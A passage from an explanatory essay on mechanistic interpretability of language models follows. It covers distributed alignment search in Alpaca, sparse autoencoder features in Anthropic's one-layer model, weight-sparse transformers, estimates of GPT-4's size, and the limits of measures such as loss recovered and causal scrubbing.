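The first two did about as well as Alpaca's 85% accuracy allows. (A score can slightly exceed the accuracy because a swap sometimes corrects a mistake.) The other two were only modestly better than a random rotation. So Alpaca very probably compares the price with each limit. The results of these comparisons were already available around layer 10 of 32, a few tokens before the end of the prompt, and the model later copied them to the final token.

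### Could the search have invented the variable?

The rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, so the training procedure might produce the right answers regardless of what the model was doing. Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on a network with the same design but random parameters, which couldn't do the task. The procedure scored up to 69%, compared with 66% for always giving the most common answer. They also found directions that made this network output "dog" and "give" instead of yes and no. They warn that very large models may be more prone to such accidental results.

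Unlike the random network's result, Alpaca's held up under new conditions. A rotation found using prices from $5.49 to $8.49 scored 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on prices from $2.51 to $5.51. It scored 0.83 when irrelevant sentences such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap" came before the instruction, and 0.83 again when the model had to say True or False. The random network's score fell to zero in all of these tests.

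Makelov and colleagues raised a different objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). A swap can change the output in the predicted way by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use, giving researchers the illusion that they have found the real variable. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their swaps. In Alpaca's case, the tests on new inputs make a pure accident unlikely, but they don't fully answer Makelov and colleagues' objection, because a normally unused pathway could also respond consistently.

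Even if the variable is real, the explanation reveals little about how the model computes it. Comparing 3.75 with 3.57 requires reading several digits in order of importance, and Wu and colleagues did not identify the heads or neurons that do this. Neither successful algorithm explains why Alpaca is wrong 15% of the time. The score was still 0.71 on questions it got wrong, so Alpaca may be using the same method and narrowly missing the right answer.

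### Nine vision models and 1,900 people

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger models have parts that are easier to understand, using human participants instead of relying on researchers' impressions. Superposition gives a reason to expect that they would, since a bigger network could give more features their own neuron.

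The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image models. (A unit here is usually a channel, which applies the same detector all over the image.) Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then saw two new images and picked the one they expected to activate it more. Random guessing would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people took part, and about 30 judged each unit.

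People were right about 80% of the time for every model, and the differences between models were mostly not significant. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and from 1 million to 400 million training images. The newest designs did slightly worse than the oldest and smallest model, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). For every model, people also learned less from artificially generated images than from real ones.

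People reached 80% because they understood what a unit responds to most strongly, but they did not understand how it behaves in general. The two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy dropped sharply, and with generated images as the explanation it was close to chance.

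This is solid evidence that size alone did not make single units clearer in these models, but the largest network in the study was smaller than GPT-2 small, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. The test would also miss any features that a large model represents more clearly in combinations of units.

### Larger models, simple behaviours

The measurements needed little change to work on large models. Nanda, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper, wrote in his summary that the engineering was painful but "nothing fundamentally broke at scale". Each of the Alpaca searches took about an hour and a half on a single processor. Wu and colleagues calculated that the rotation for a model with 176 billion parameters would have 205 million adjustable numbers, which they considered feasible. Even for Alpaca, searching ten tokens at once would have required 1.6 billion, which was too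 many.

Interpreting the measurements was harder. The Chinchilla analysis took many months of manual work and only partly explained one group of heads. Nanda guessed that the details are about equally messy in models of any size, and concluded that researchers could reasonably keep working on small models, where experiments are much faster. His guess is plausible, given how much the name circuit in GPT-2 small changes with the wording of a sentence, but evidence from one behaviour in one large model can't establish it.

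Both studies also examined behaviours that a person could describe in a line or two. Wu and colleagues had little choice, because they tried mathematics, logic and programming tasks on several open models of the time and mostly struggled to find any that the models did well. The two studies are therefore much better evidence that the methods work on larger models than that they work on more complicated behaviours.

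## Splitting a one-layer model into features

The studies of Chinchilla and Alpaca each explained part of one behaviour in a large model. In work reported in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic instead took one of the simplest language models with an MLP layer and tried to break down everything in that layer into parts a person can understand.

The model has one attention layer and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of public text, unusually many for such a small model, because they suspected that long training leads to cleaner features. Only the unembedding and a rescaling step come after the MLP layer, so whatever the layer adds to the residual stream affects the logits almost directly, which makes it much easier to check what a part of the layer does.

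If superposition is common, the parts to look for are directions that combine many neurons. Dictionary learning aims to find a set of these directions, called the dictionary, so that every activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them.

### The sparse autoencoder

Bricken and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features out of a large set. If $x$ is the list of 512 neuron activations at one token, the autoencoder calculates

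$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature. Row $i$ of the matrix $W_e$ determines when feature $i$ is active, and column $i$ of $W_d$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The vectors $b_d$ and $b_e$ are constants that the autoencoder also learns. Over a set $X$ of activation vectors, training reduces

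$$L = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activations of all the features and multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$, which penalizes using many features at once. Every column of $W_d$ has length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid this penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the activations.

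Suppose $x$ contains just one feature, with strength $a$. The best activation for it minimises $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a feature of strength 5 gets an activation of 4.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 gets zero. The penalty therefore keeps the description short, but makes the reconstruction slightly wrong even when the autoencoder has found the right direction.

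Countless combinations of thousands of feature activations would add up to the same vector of 512 numbers, so the activations can be worked out only because few features are active at once. Even then, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the sparsest answer. There are stronger algorithms for dictionary learning than autoencoders, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might extract features the transformer itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same structure as an MLP layer, so it is probably about as good at separating features as the model is.

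The researchers trained the autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors and tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Some features stopped being active during training, so at four points they reset these to point towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Most of the analysis concerns a dictionary of 4,096 features. Its autoencoder has about 4.2 million weights, 32 times as many as the MLP layer it describes.

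### A feature for Arabic script

One of the 4,096 features is active on text in Arabic script, which is used for Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic. The researchers wrote a program that recognises this script and compared its output with the feature's activations. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5, so a weak activation is not a reliable sign of Arabic script.

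The feature also misses some Arabic. It was inactive on several uses of the prefix "al-" ("the"), but another Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Across 40 million tokens, the correlation between the feature and the program's output was 0.74.

The autoencoder learns only from the neurons' activations, not from the model's output, so the feature's effect on that output is an independent test of its interpretation. Multiplying the feature's direction by the model's remaining matrices showed that the feature mainly raises the logits of Arabic characters and of tokens that form parts of them. When the researchers subtracted the feature from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also held features at a high activation while the model generated text, and the text matched the interpretations of those features.

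No single neuron matches this feature, so anyone studying the neurons one at a time would have missed it. The researchers looked at the 20 pieces of text that activated each neuron most strongly and found Arabic for only one neuron, in just one of its 20 examples. The feature's direction draws substantially on 27 neurons. The neuron whose activations are most similar to the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

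Finally, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same text from a different random start, and trained a new autoencoder on it. The new dictionary also had an Arabic feature, and its activations correlated at 0.91 with those of the first. Across all features, the median correlation with the closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But the two Arabic features' effects on the logits correlated at only 0.23. Both features strongly raise Arabic tokens, but they also have small, apparently random effects on thousands of other tokens, as one would expect if features share neurons and interfere with each other.

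This is strong evidence that the feature is real and that the model uses it. But the researchers chose it, along with features for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters), because a program can easily recognise these kinds of text. They could not run the same tests on a feature for fantasy games.

### How much of the layer the features explain

Of the 4,096 features, 168 were dead, meaning they were never active in 100 million tokens. Another 292 were active less than once per million tokens and had other odd properties. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups, leaving 3,636.

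One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, then rated a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He scored them from 0 to 14 on how confident he was in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the effects on the logits. To avoid judging only the strongest activations, he separately rated examples from 412 intervals across the features' activation ranges. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess what the typical neuron represented.

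The difference is huge, but it comes from one person who helped write the paper. The intervals were also equally spaced, so rare strong activations counted as much as common weak ones, and the interpretations fit the strong ones better. The score for neurons is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's later claim that most neurons in language models have one main meaning, but he studied much larger models with better tools.

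Understanding the typical feature is not enough if the features leave out much of what the layer does. To measure this, the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Each $L$ is the model's loss in predicting text, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is its loss with all the neurons set to zero. The dictionary of 4,096 features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 32 times as many features, recovered 94.5%.

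Bricken and colleagues warned readers to take these figures "with a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of rare features, so each further percentage point would take more features than the last. Some features probably still mix several meanings at weak activations. Setting every neuron to zero is an especially harsh comparison, so the percentages are likely overestimates. In informal experiments, they reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer.

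Another reason not to read 79% as the share of the layer that anyone understands is that the reconstruction uses every feature's exact activation, including those of features nobody can interpret. A stricter test would use activations that a language model predicts from written descriptions of the features. Bricken and colleagues estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens, if done naively with 100,000 features.

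### One base64 feature becomes three

The features a researcher finds depend on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, one was active on all base64 text. With 4,096, there were three base64 features, and with 16,384 there were many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Two of the three features were easy to understand. One was mostly active on letters and the other on digits. They predicted nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature made another digit less likely, which makes sense because the program that cuts text into tokens would have combined two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text, which the strings for the other two did not contain. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, which is a good sign for a method meant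 to discover what a model represents.

Splitting also explained some features that had looked like mistakes. Small dictionaries contained features that were active on every instance of one token, such as a "P" at the start of a word. Representing this in an MLP layer would be redundant, because the rest of the model already has access to the current token. Larger dictionaries contained many features for "P" in different contexts, each with its own effect on the output. The small dictionaries had presumably merged them. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred features for "the", including separate ones for different branches of mathematics.

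Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model has an ideal set of features, with similar ones pointing in similar directions, and that a small dictionary summarizes them. If so, the exact size of the dictionary matters little. They also consider that some features might form continuous families, in which case splitting could go on indefinitely and there would be no correct number of features. The question remains open because rarer features were still appearing in the largest dictionaries.

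A coarse breakdown of the model into features can be more useful than a detailed one. A dictionary of 512 features showed how the model writes variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. A feature active on capitals makes an underscore more likely, and the underscore activates another feature that makes capitals more likely. Other behaviours were visible only in a larger dictionary, such as a chain of features that seemed to reproduce a memorised phrase from software licences, "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE".

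### Results from other models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had used the same method a few weeks before Bricken and colleagues. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, they applied sparse autoencoders to two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They mainly studied the residual stream and used one matrix both to detect features and to rebuild the activations. Training one autoencoder took less than an hour on a single processor.

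They scored written descriptions of their features with the method Bills and colleagues had developed for neurons. The features scored well above random directions and above those found by standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last one. Many descriptions were also poor even when the average score was high. The first five features in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

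Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features help to explain the model's behaviour, using the name task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. They ran the 410-million-parameter model on a sentence and replaced some of the features' activations with those from a version that had a different indirect object, such as Vanessa instead of Bob. To get the new answer, they needed to replace fewer features than principal components, which are the directions in which activations vary most. This is better evidence than the description scores because it tests what the model does with the features.

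The reconstructions still missed a lot. When the researchers replaced the residual stream after one layer of the smaller model with its reconstruction, perplexity rose from 25 to 40, meaning the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell from 1 in 25 to 1 in 40. Their method also worked less well on MLP layers, where many features died. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features were active enough to score, so there were fewer working features than neurons.

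Nanda replicated the Anthropic result on another one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues published his summary alongside their paper. A significant fraction of his features were interpretable, and 92% of them were spread over more than ten neurons. He also found that the direction used to detect a feature usually differs considerably from the one used to reconstruct it, which suggests that using a single matrix for both, as Cunningham and colleagues did, is too restrictive.

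More than half of his features were almost never active, and nearly all of these detected the same direction. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. The same direction appeared when he retrained the autoencoder from other random starting values, so it seems to be a property of the model. He could not work out what it represents.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

An autoencoder could pick up patterns in the text that merely pass through the network, and its features would look meaningful even if the network had learned nothing. Finding the same features in two transformers trained on the same text doesn't rule this out.

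Bricken and colleagues tested it by shuffling the numbers within each of their transformer's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the scrambled model. Many of the resulting features were active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others, which the researchers could not interpret, were active on arbitrary-looking fragments of code or mathematical text.

However, when Claude, Anthropic's language model, described features and predicted their activations, the median score was higher for the scrambled model than for the trained one. The scrambled model had more features that are active on a single token, which are very easy to describe. The other tests favoured the trained model. Jermyn rated its features higher, and Claude predicted which tokens a feature makes more likely with a median accuracy of 74%, compared with 50%, or chance, for the scrambled model.

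*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained parameters with random ones in several ways and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each version. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated that feature.

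The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more clearly in smaller ones. They fell to around chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, which removed even the token's identity. So a network apparently doesn't need to learn anything to get a high score, as long as the same token always enters it as the same vector.

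The features still differed between the random and trained networks. In the random networks, most were active on only one or a few tokens, however deep the layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found anything of value in a trained model, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing of value there.

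(They also write that automatic scores "discriminated effectively" between trained and random models in the Anthropic study. That is hard to square with the higher median that Bricken and colleagues report for their scrambled model.)

This objection is serious for any claim that relies mainly on description scores. It matters much less for the Arabic feature, because removing that feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. A random network can't pass such a test, since its predictions are useless to begin with. The objection also matters much less for Cunningham and colleagues' experiment with names, but their comparison of description scores is harder to interpret without a random network as a baseline.

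### Building a model without the problem

An autoencoder is meant to untangle a model's features after training. Bricken and colleagues had first hoped to train a model that needed no untangling, which they thought would be valuable for research even if it performed much worse. They went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

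*Towards Monosemanticity* explains why with a small example. Suppose a text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, only one of which is present at a time, and a different token follows each. The model has a single neuron that can only be on or off. The model's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the correct token.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly. In the other three cases it has to spread its prediction over three tokens, so the average loss is

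$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron is on for both A and B, two tokens always remain possible, and the loss is

$$\ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

Training will therefore favour the neuron with two meanings. The model has stopped distinguishing A from B, and because nobody could recover them separately from the neuron's activation, this isn't superposition.

The example depends on the model having fewer neurons than features. With one neuron per feature, the loss would be zero and the model would gain nothing by combining features. But Bricken and colleagues thought that language has far more useful features than any model has neurons, and concluded that changing the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model. Autoencoders don't necessarily have this problem because they are trained to minimize squared error instead.

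OpenAI researchers later had more success by restricting the connections between neurons. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero, a much milder limit than allowing only one active neuron. Because the number of nonzero weights was fixed, they could add neurons to a model without adding connections.

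The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One is active for both single and double marks, and the other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The model still does the task almost perfectly when all its other parts are fixed at their average activations. By comparison,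 the smallest parts of the circuit for names in GPT-2 small are whole attention heads.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute this average, and predicted that the model would then close nested lists with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting this unexpected failure was a much harder test of their explanation than describing examples they had already seen.

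These results are consistent with those of Bricken and colleagues, who had experimented with sparse activations rather than sparse weights and had ruled out only a fully monosemantic model. Some parts of the OpenAI circuits still have several meanings, especially in harder tasks, but the models come fairly close to what the Anthropic researchers had wanted and given up on. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

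Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. Instead, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks translating between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest doing the same for a narrow but important part of a frontier model's behaviour, such as deception. So far they have shown it only for a four-layer model and two simple tasks.

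## How far these results stood from GPT-4

GPT-4 was almost certainly larger than every network in these studies, but nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how much larger. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, describes a transformer trained to predict the next token on public and licensed data, then adjusted using human feedback. Citing competition and safety, OpenAI gave no details about the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method or dataset construction.

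Outside researchers therefore couldn't apply any of the methods described so far to GPT-4, because all of them require a model's parameters or activations. The researchers also couldn't count the parts of the model they would have to explain.

### Two estimates, and whether they fit together

An unconfirmed report in 2023 put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters. People have repeated the number ever since, and *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) does so without giving a source. Epoch AI, the research institute that published Erdil's article, estimates that training GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications. OpenAI has confirmed neither number.

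Other guesses were much further out. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) extrapolated from a graph of GPT-4's loss on computer code and arrived at roughly 17 trillion parameters and 28 trillion training tokens. A common approximation makes it possible to check such guesses. For a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, the training compute is

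$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The guess of 17 trillion parameters therefore implies nearly $3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, about 140 times Epoch AI's estimate.

The same formula shows that 1.8 trillion parameters and $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP are a slightly odd pair. If GPT-4 used every parameter for every token, that much compute would be enough for only about 1.9 trillion training tokens, or one per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance between size and data, and used the result to build Chinchilla, which they trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Their results suggest that a model trained with Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's compute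 should have around 400 billion parameters.

If both estimates are right, OpenAI either made GPT-4 far too large for its budget or, more plausibly, built it to use only some of its parameters for each token. Developers had already built models of that kind, called mixture-of-experts models, including the Switch transformer, which had 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021. If GPT-4 is one too, it does less computation for each token than its 1.8 trillion parameters suggest, but researchers would still have all of those parameters to explain.

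If GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion parameters, it is about 14,500 times the size of GPT-2 small and 26 times the size of Chinchilla. By Epoch AI's estimate, it took about 35 times as much compute to train as Chinchilla.

### The cases side by side

The table compares the main studies with GPT-4. Most compute figures come from the formula above, using about 300 billion training tokens for Pythia and 1 trillion for the model underlying Alpaca. For the two smallest networks, the parameter and compute figures exclude the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits.

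| Model | Parameters | Layers | Neurons | Training compute (FLOP) | What researchers explained | Share of the model covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition network | 0.2 million | 1 | 512 | under $10^{15}$ | Addition on a 113-hour clock, which is all it does | Nearly everything; formulas fit 433 of 512 neurons |
| Anthropic's one-layer language model | 0.2 million | 1 | 512 | about $10^{17}$ | Features in the MLP layer | 79% of the MLP layer's loss recovered with 4,096 features |
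| GPT-2 small (names) | 124 million | 12 | 36,864 | not published | Choosing the right name in one kind of sentence | 26 of 144 heads, no MLP layers |
| GPT-2 small (years) | 124 million | 12 | 36,864 | not published | Choosing an end year later than the start year | 7 heads and 4 MLP layers |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 307,200 | not published | What activates single neurons | Descriptions capture over half the variance for 1.7% of neurons |
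| Pythia (largest studied) | 6.9 billion | 32 | 524,000 | about $10^{22}$ | Which neurons detect about 100 chosen features | A few neurons per feature |
| Alpaca | 7 billion | 32 | 352,000 | about $4 \times 10^{22}$ | Two comparisons behind a yes or no answer | Where the results are stored, but not how the model computes them |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 80 | 2.6 million | $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ | Turning a chosen option into its letter | 45 of 5,200 parts, for the last step |
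| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion (unconfirmed) | undisclosed | perhaps 50 million | $2 \times 10^{25}$ (estimate) | Nothing | None |

The most complete explanation is of a network that does nothing but add, and the studies of the largest models are among the narrowest.

### Neurons are not parameters

People often mix up neurons and parameters, which makes the distance look much larger than it was. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular explanation of the one-layer study, puts GPT-4 at "over 100 billion neurons". A large language model could plausibly have that many parameters, but not that many neurons.

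OpenAI did publish the dimensions of GPT-3. It has 96 layers, a residual stream of 12,288 numbers, and 49,152 neurons in each MLP layer, four times the width of the stream. That makes about 4.7 million neurons in a model with 175 billion parameters. Each neuron has 12,288 parameters for reading from the stream and another 12,288 for writing to it, so the neurons account for about 116 billion of the parameters. Most of the rest are in the attention heads. The same calculation gives 2.6 million neurons for Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters.

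GPT-3 has about 37,000 parameters per neuron. If GPT-4 has a similar ratio and 1.8 trillion parameters, it has around 50 million neurons. It can't have 100 billion, because each neuron would then have only 18 parameters, enough to read from and write to a residual stream with only nine dimensions.

GPT-4 may have 1,200 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but it would have only about 160 times as many neurons, because each neuron in a larger model connects to a wider residual stream. OpenAI had already described all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL automatically. Describing 160 times as many would be a large job but not an absurd one, and the number of neurons was a smaller obstacle than the poor quality of most of the descriptions.

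### Why size ratios mislead

The Chinchilla study explained very little of Chinchilla, and the factor of 26 between Chinchilla and GPT-4 in the table measures only their difference in size, not how much of the model was explained.

The GPT-2 small figures have a similar problem. The name circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%. That is the share of heads that help complete one kind of sentence, not the share of the model that anyone understood. At least two of those heads also help choose an end year, and explaining another behaviour might involve the same heads again, so researchers can't add up the percentages to get the share of the model they have explained. They also have no list of everything GPT-2 small can do, so nobody knows how many behaviours are left to explain.

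Lieberum and colleagues studied only how Chinchilla finds the letter of the answer to a multiple-choice question, not how it knows the answer. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Hoffmann and colleagues report 67.6% for Chinchilla and OpenAI reports 86.4% for GPT-4, both with five worked examples in the prompt. Chinchilla could already match options to letters, so GPT-4's advantage presumably comes mostly from knowing more answers, which the explanation would not have covered even if it had carried over to GPT-4 perfectly.

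Parameter counts are also a poor guide to what a model can do. Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same training compute and a quarter of the parameters. According to Erdil, by December 2024 the openly available Llama 3.3, with only 70 billion parameters, had better overall benchmark results than the original GPT-4. He also guesses that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, has around 200 billion. A gap measured in parameters would therefore have shrunk as smaller models matched GPT-4's abilities, even with no further interpretability research.

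### Testing a whole explanation at once

A better measure would be how much of a model's performance an explanation accounts for. Loss recovered, which was used for Anthropic's one-layer model, is one attempt at this, but a reconstruction can be accurate even if nobody understands it.

Causal scrubbing, a method that Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation of what information each part of a circuit uses. If the explanation is correct, researchers should be able to change anything else in a part's input without worsening the model's performance.

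Take the claim that the early heads in the name circuit pass on where "John" first appeared, but not the name itself. If the claim is right, the model should do equally well when those heads receive a sentence about other people, as long as the repeated name stands in the same position. Wang and colleagues did experiments of this kind on particular groups of heads. Causal scrubbing does it for the whole explanation together:

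1. The researcher writes down which parts of the network matter and what information each one passes on.
2. For each of those parts, a program picks a random input that matches the original in the relevant information, and uses the part's activation on that input instead. The parts that the explanation leaves out get activations from inputs picked without any such condition.
3. The program makes all the replacements at once, working back from the output, and measures the loss.

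The score has the same form as loss recovered:

$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the model's output comes from an unrelated input. A low score means the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

A high score is harder to interpret than a low one. Suppose someone explains a network by saying that every part uses everything in the input. No other input would then count as a match, so the program would replace nothing, and the explanation would score 100%. A high score is therefore only impressive if the explanation rules out a lot. The score also applies only to the inputs in the test, so a perfect score on sentences about Mary and John would not explain the rest of GPT-2 small's behavior.

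### When 94% recovered means a thousandth of the compute

A more basic problem with loss recovered is that it compares a reconstruction with a model missing a vital part, and almost anything looks good by that comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection about the residual stream. Setting the whole stream to zero at some layer destroys nearly everything the model has computed so far, so the loss becomes very large, and even a bad reconstruction recovers most of the difference.

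They propose asking instead how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss. This is possible because loss depends on compute in a very regular way. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI fitted the formula

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and the formula predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of code accurately. The constant $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. Once the constants are known, one can also use the formula backwards, to go from a loss to the compute that would produce it:

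$$C = \left(\frac{L - c}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

OpenAI did not give its constants in the technical report, but Hoffmann and colleagues published a similar formula based on their own models:

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives a loss of 1.94. Suppose an explanation replaces part of Chinchilla and makes its predictions somewhat worse, while setting the same part to zero would raise the loss to 10, about what a model would get by guessing at random among 22,000 tokens. The next table shows which ordinary models would have the same loss as Chinchilla with this replacement, if developers reduced parameters and training data by the same factor.

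| Compute of the matching model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 | 100% |
| 1/10 | 22 billion | 440 billion | 2.04 | 98.7% |
| 1/100 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 | 96.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 2.2 billion | 44 billion | 2.39 | 94.4% |

So an explanation could recover more than 94% of the loss and still leave Chinchilla predicting text no better than a model with a thousandth of its training compute. The percentage is high because the gap between losses of 1.94 and 10 is so large. Most of that gap comes from things even a weak model learns, such as common words and basic grammar, and nearly all the difference between a strong model and a weak one is in the last few percent.

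The example assumes a loss of 10, but it is realistic. When Gao and colleagues replaced the residual stream at one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder's reconstruction, they recovered 98.2% of the loss, and the result matched a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. If Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute is right, that is still more than three times the compute used for Chinchilla. Because the measure is relative, OpenAI could report it without disclosing GPT-4's training compute.

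This is also why comparing the 98.2% with the 79% from Anthropic's one-layer model doesn't show that GPT-4 is the better understood of the two. Bricken and colleagues set only the MLP layer to zero. Their baseline was less extreme because the rest of the model could still make predictions from the current token and from what the attention layer had gathered.

Equivalent compute is less misleading than loss recovered, but it has some of the same limits. It doesn't measure whether anyone understands the features in the reconstruction. Two models with the same average loss can also be good at different things. A reconstruction might predict ordinary text almost perfectly but lose a rare ability that hardly affects the average, and that ability might be what a safety researcher is looking for.

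### What the 2023 methods would have cost

Bricken and colleagues also calculated what it might take to use sparse autoencoders on much larger models. Their example is a single MLP layer with 10,000 neurons and a dictionary with 100 times as many features. That makes a million features. Each feature needs 10,000 parameters to detect it and another 10,000 to reconstruct it:

$$2 \times 10{,}000 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 20 \text{ billion}$$

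The 20 billion parameters are for one layer's dictionary, and the count grows with the square of the layer's width. Chinchilla has 32,768 neurons per layer, so a 100-fold dictionary for one of its layers would have about 215 billion parameters, three times as many as Chinchilla. Dictionaries for all 80 layers would have 17 trillion. Astral Codex Ten concluded from the 20-billion example that interpreting GPT-4 would take an interpreter of about the same size, which looks optimistic for a complete set of 100-fold dictionaries.

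Nobody knew in 2023 whether a large model would need 100 times as many features as neurons. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 8 times as many. At that ratio, the dictionaries for Chinchilla would have 1.4 trillion parameters in total, still 20 times as many as the model itself.

An autoencoder might also need a substantial fraction of the original model's training text, because many features are rare. Bricken and colleagues thought training the autoencoder could plausibly cost more than training the original model.

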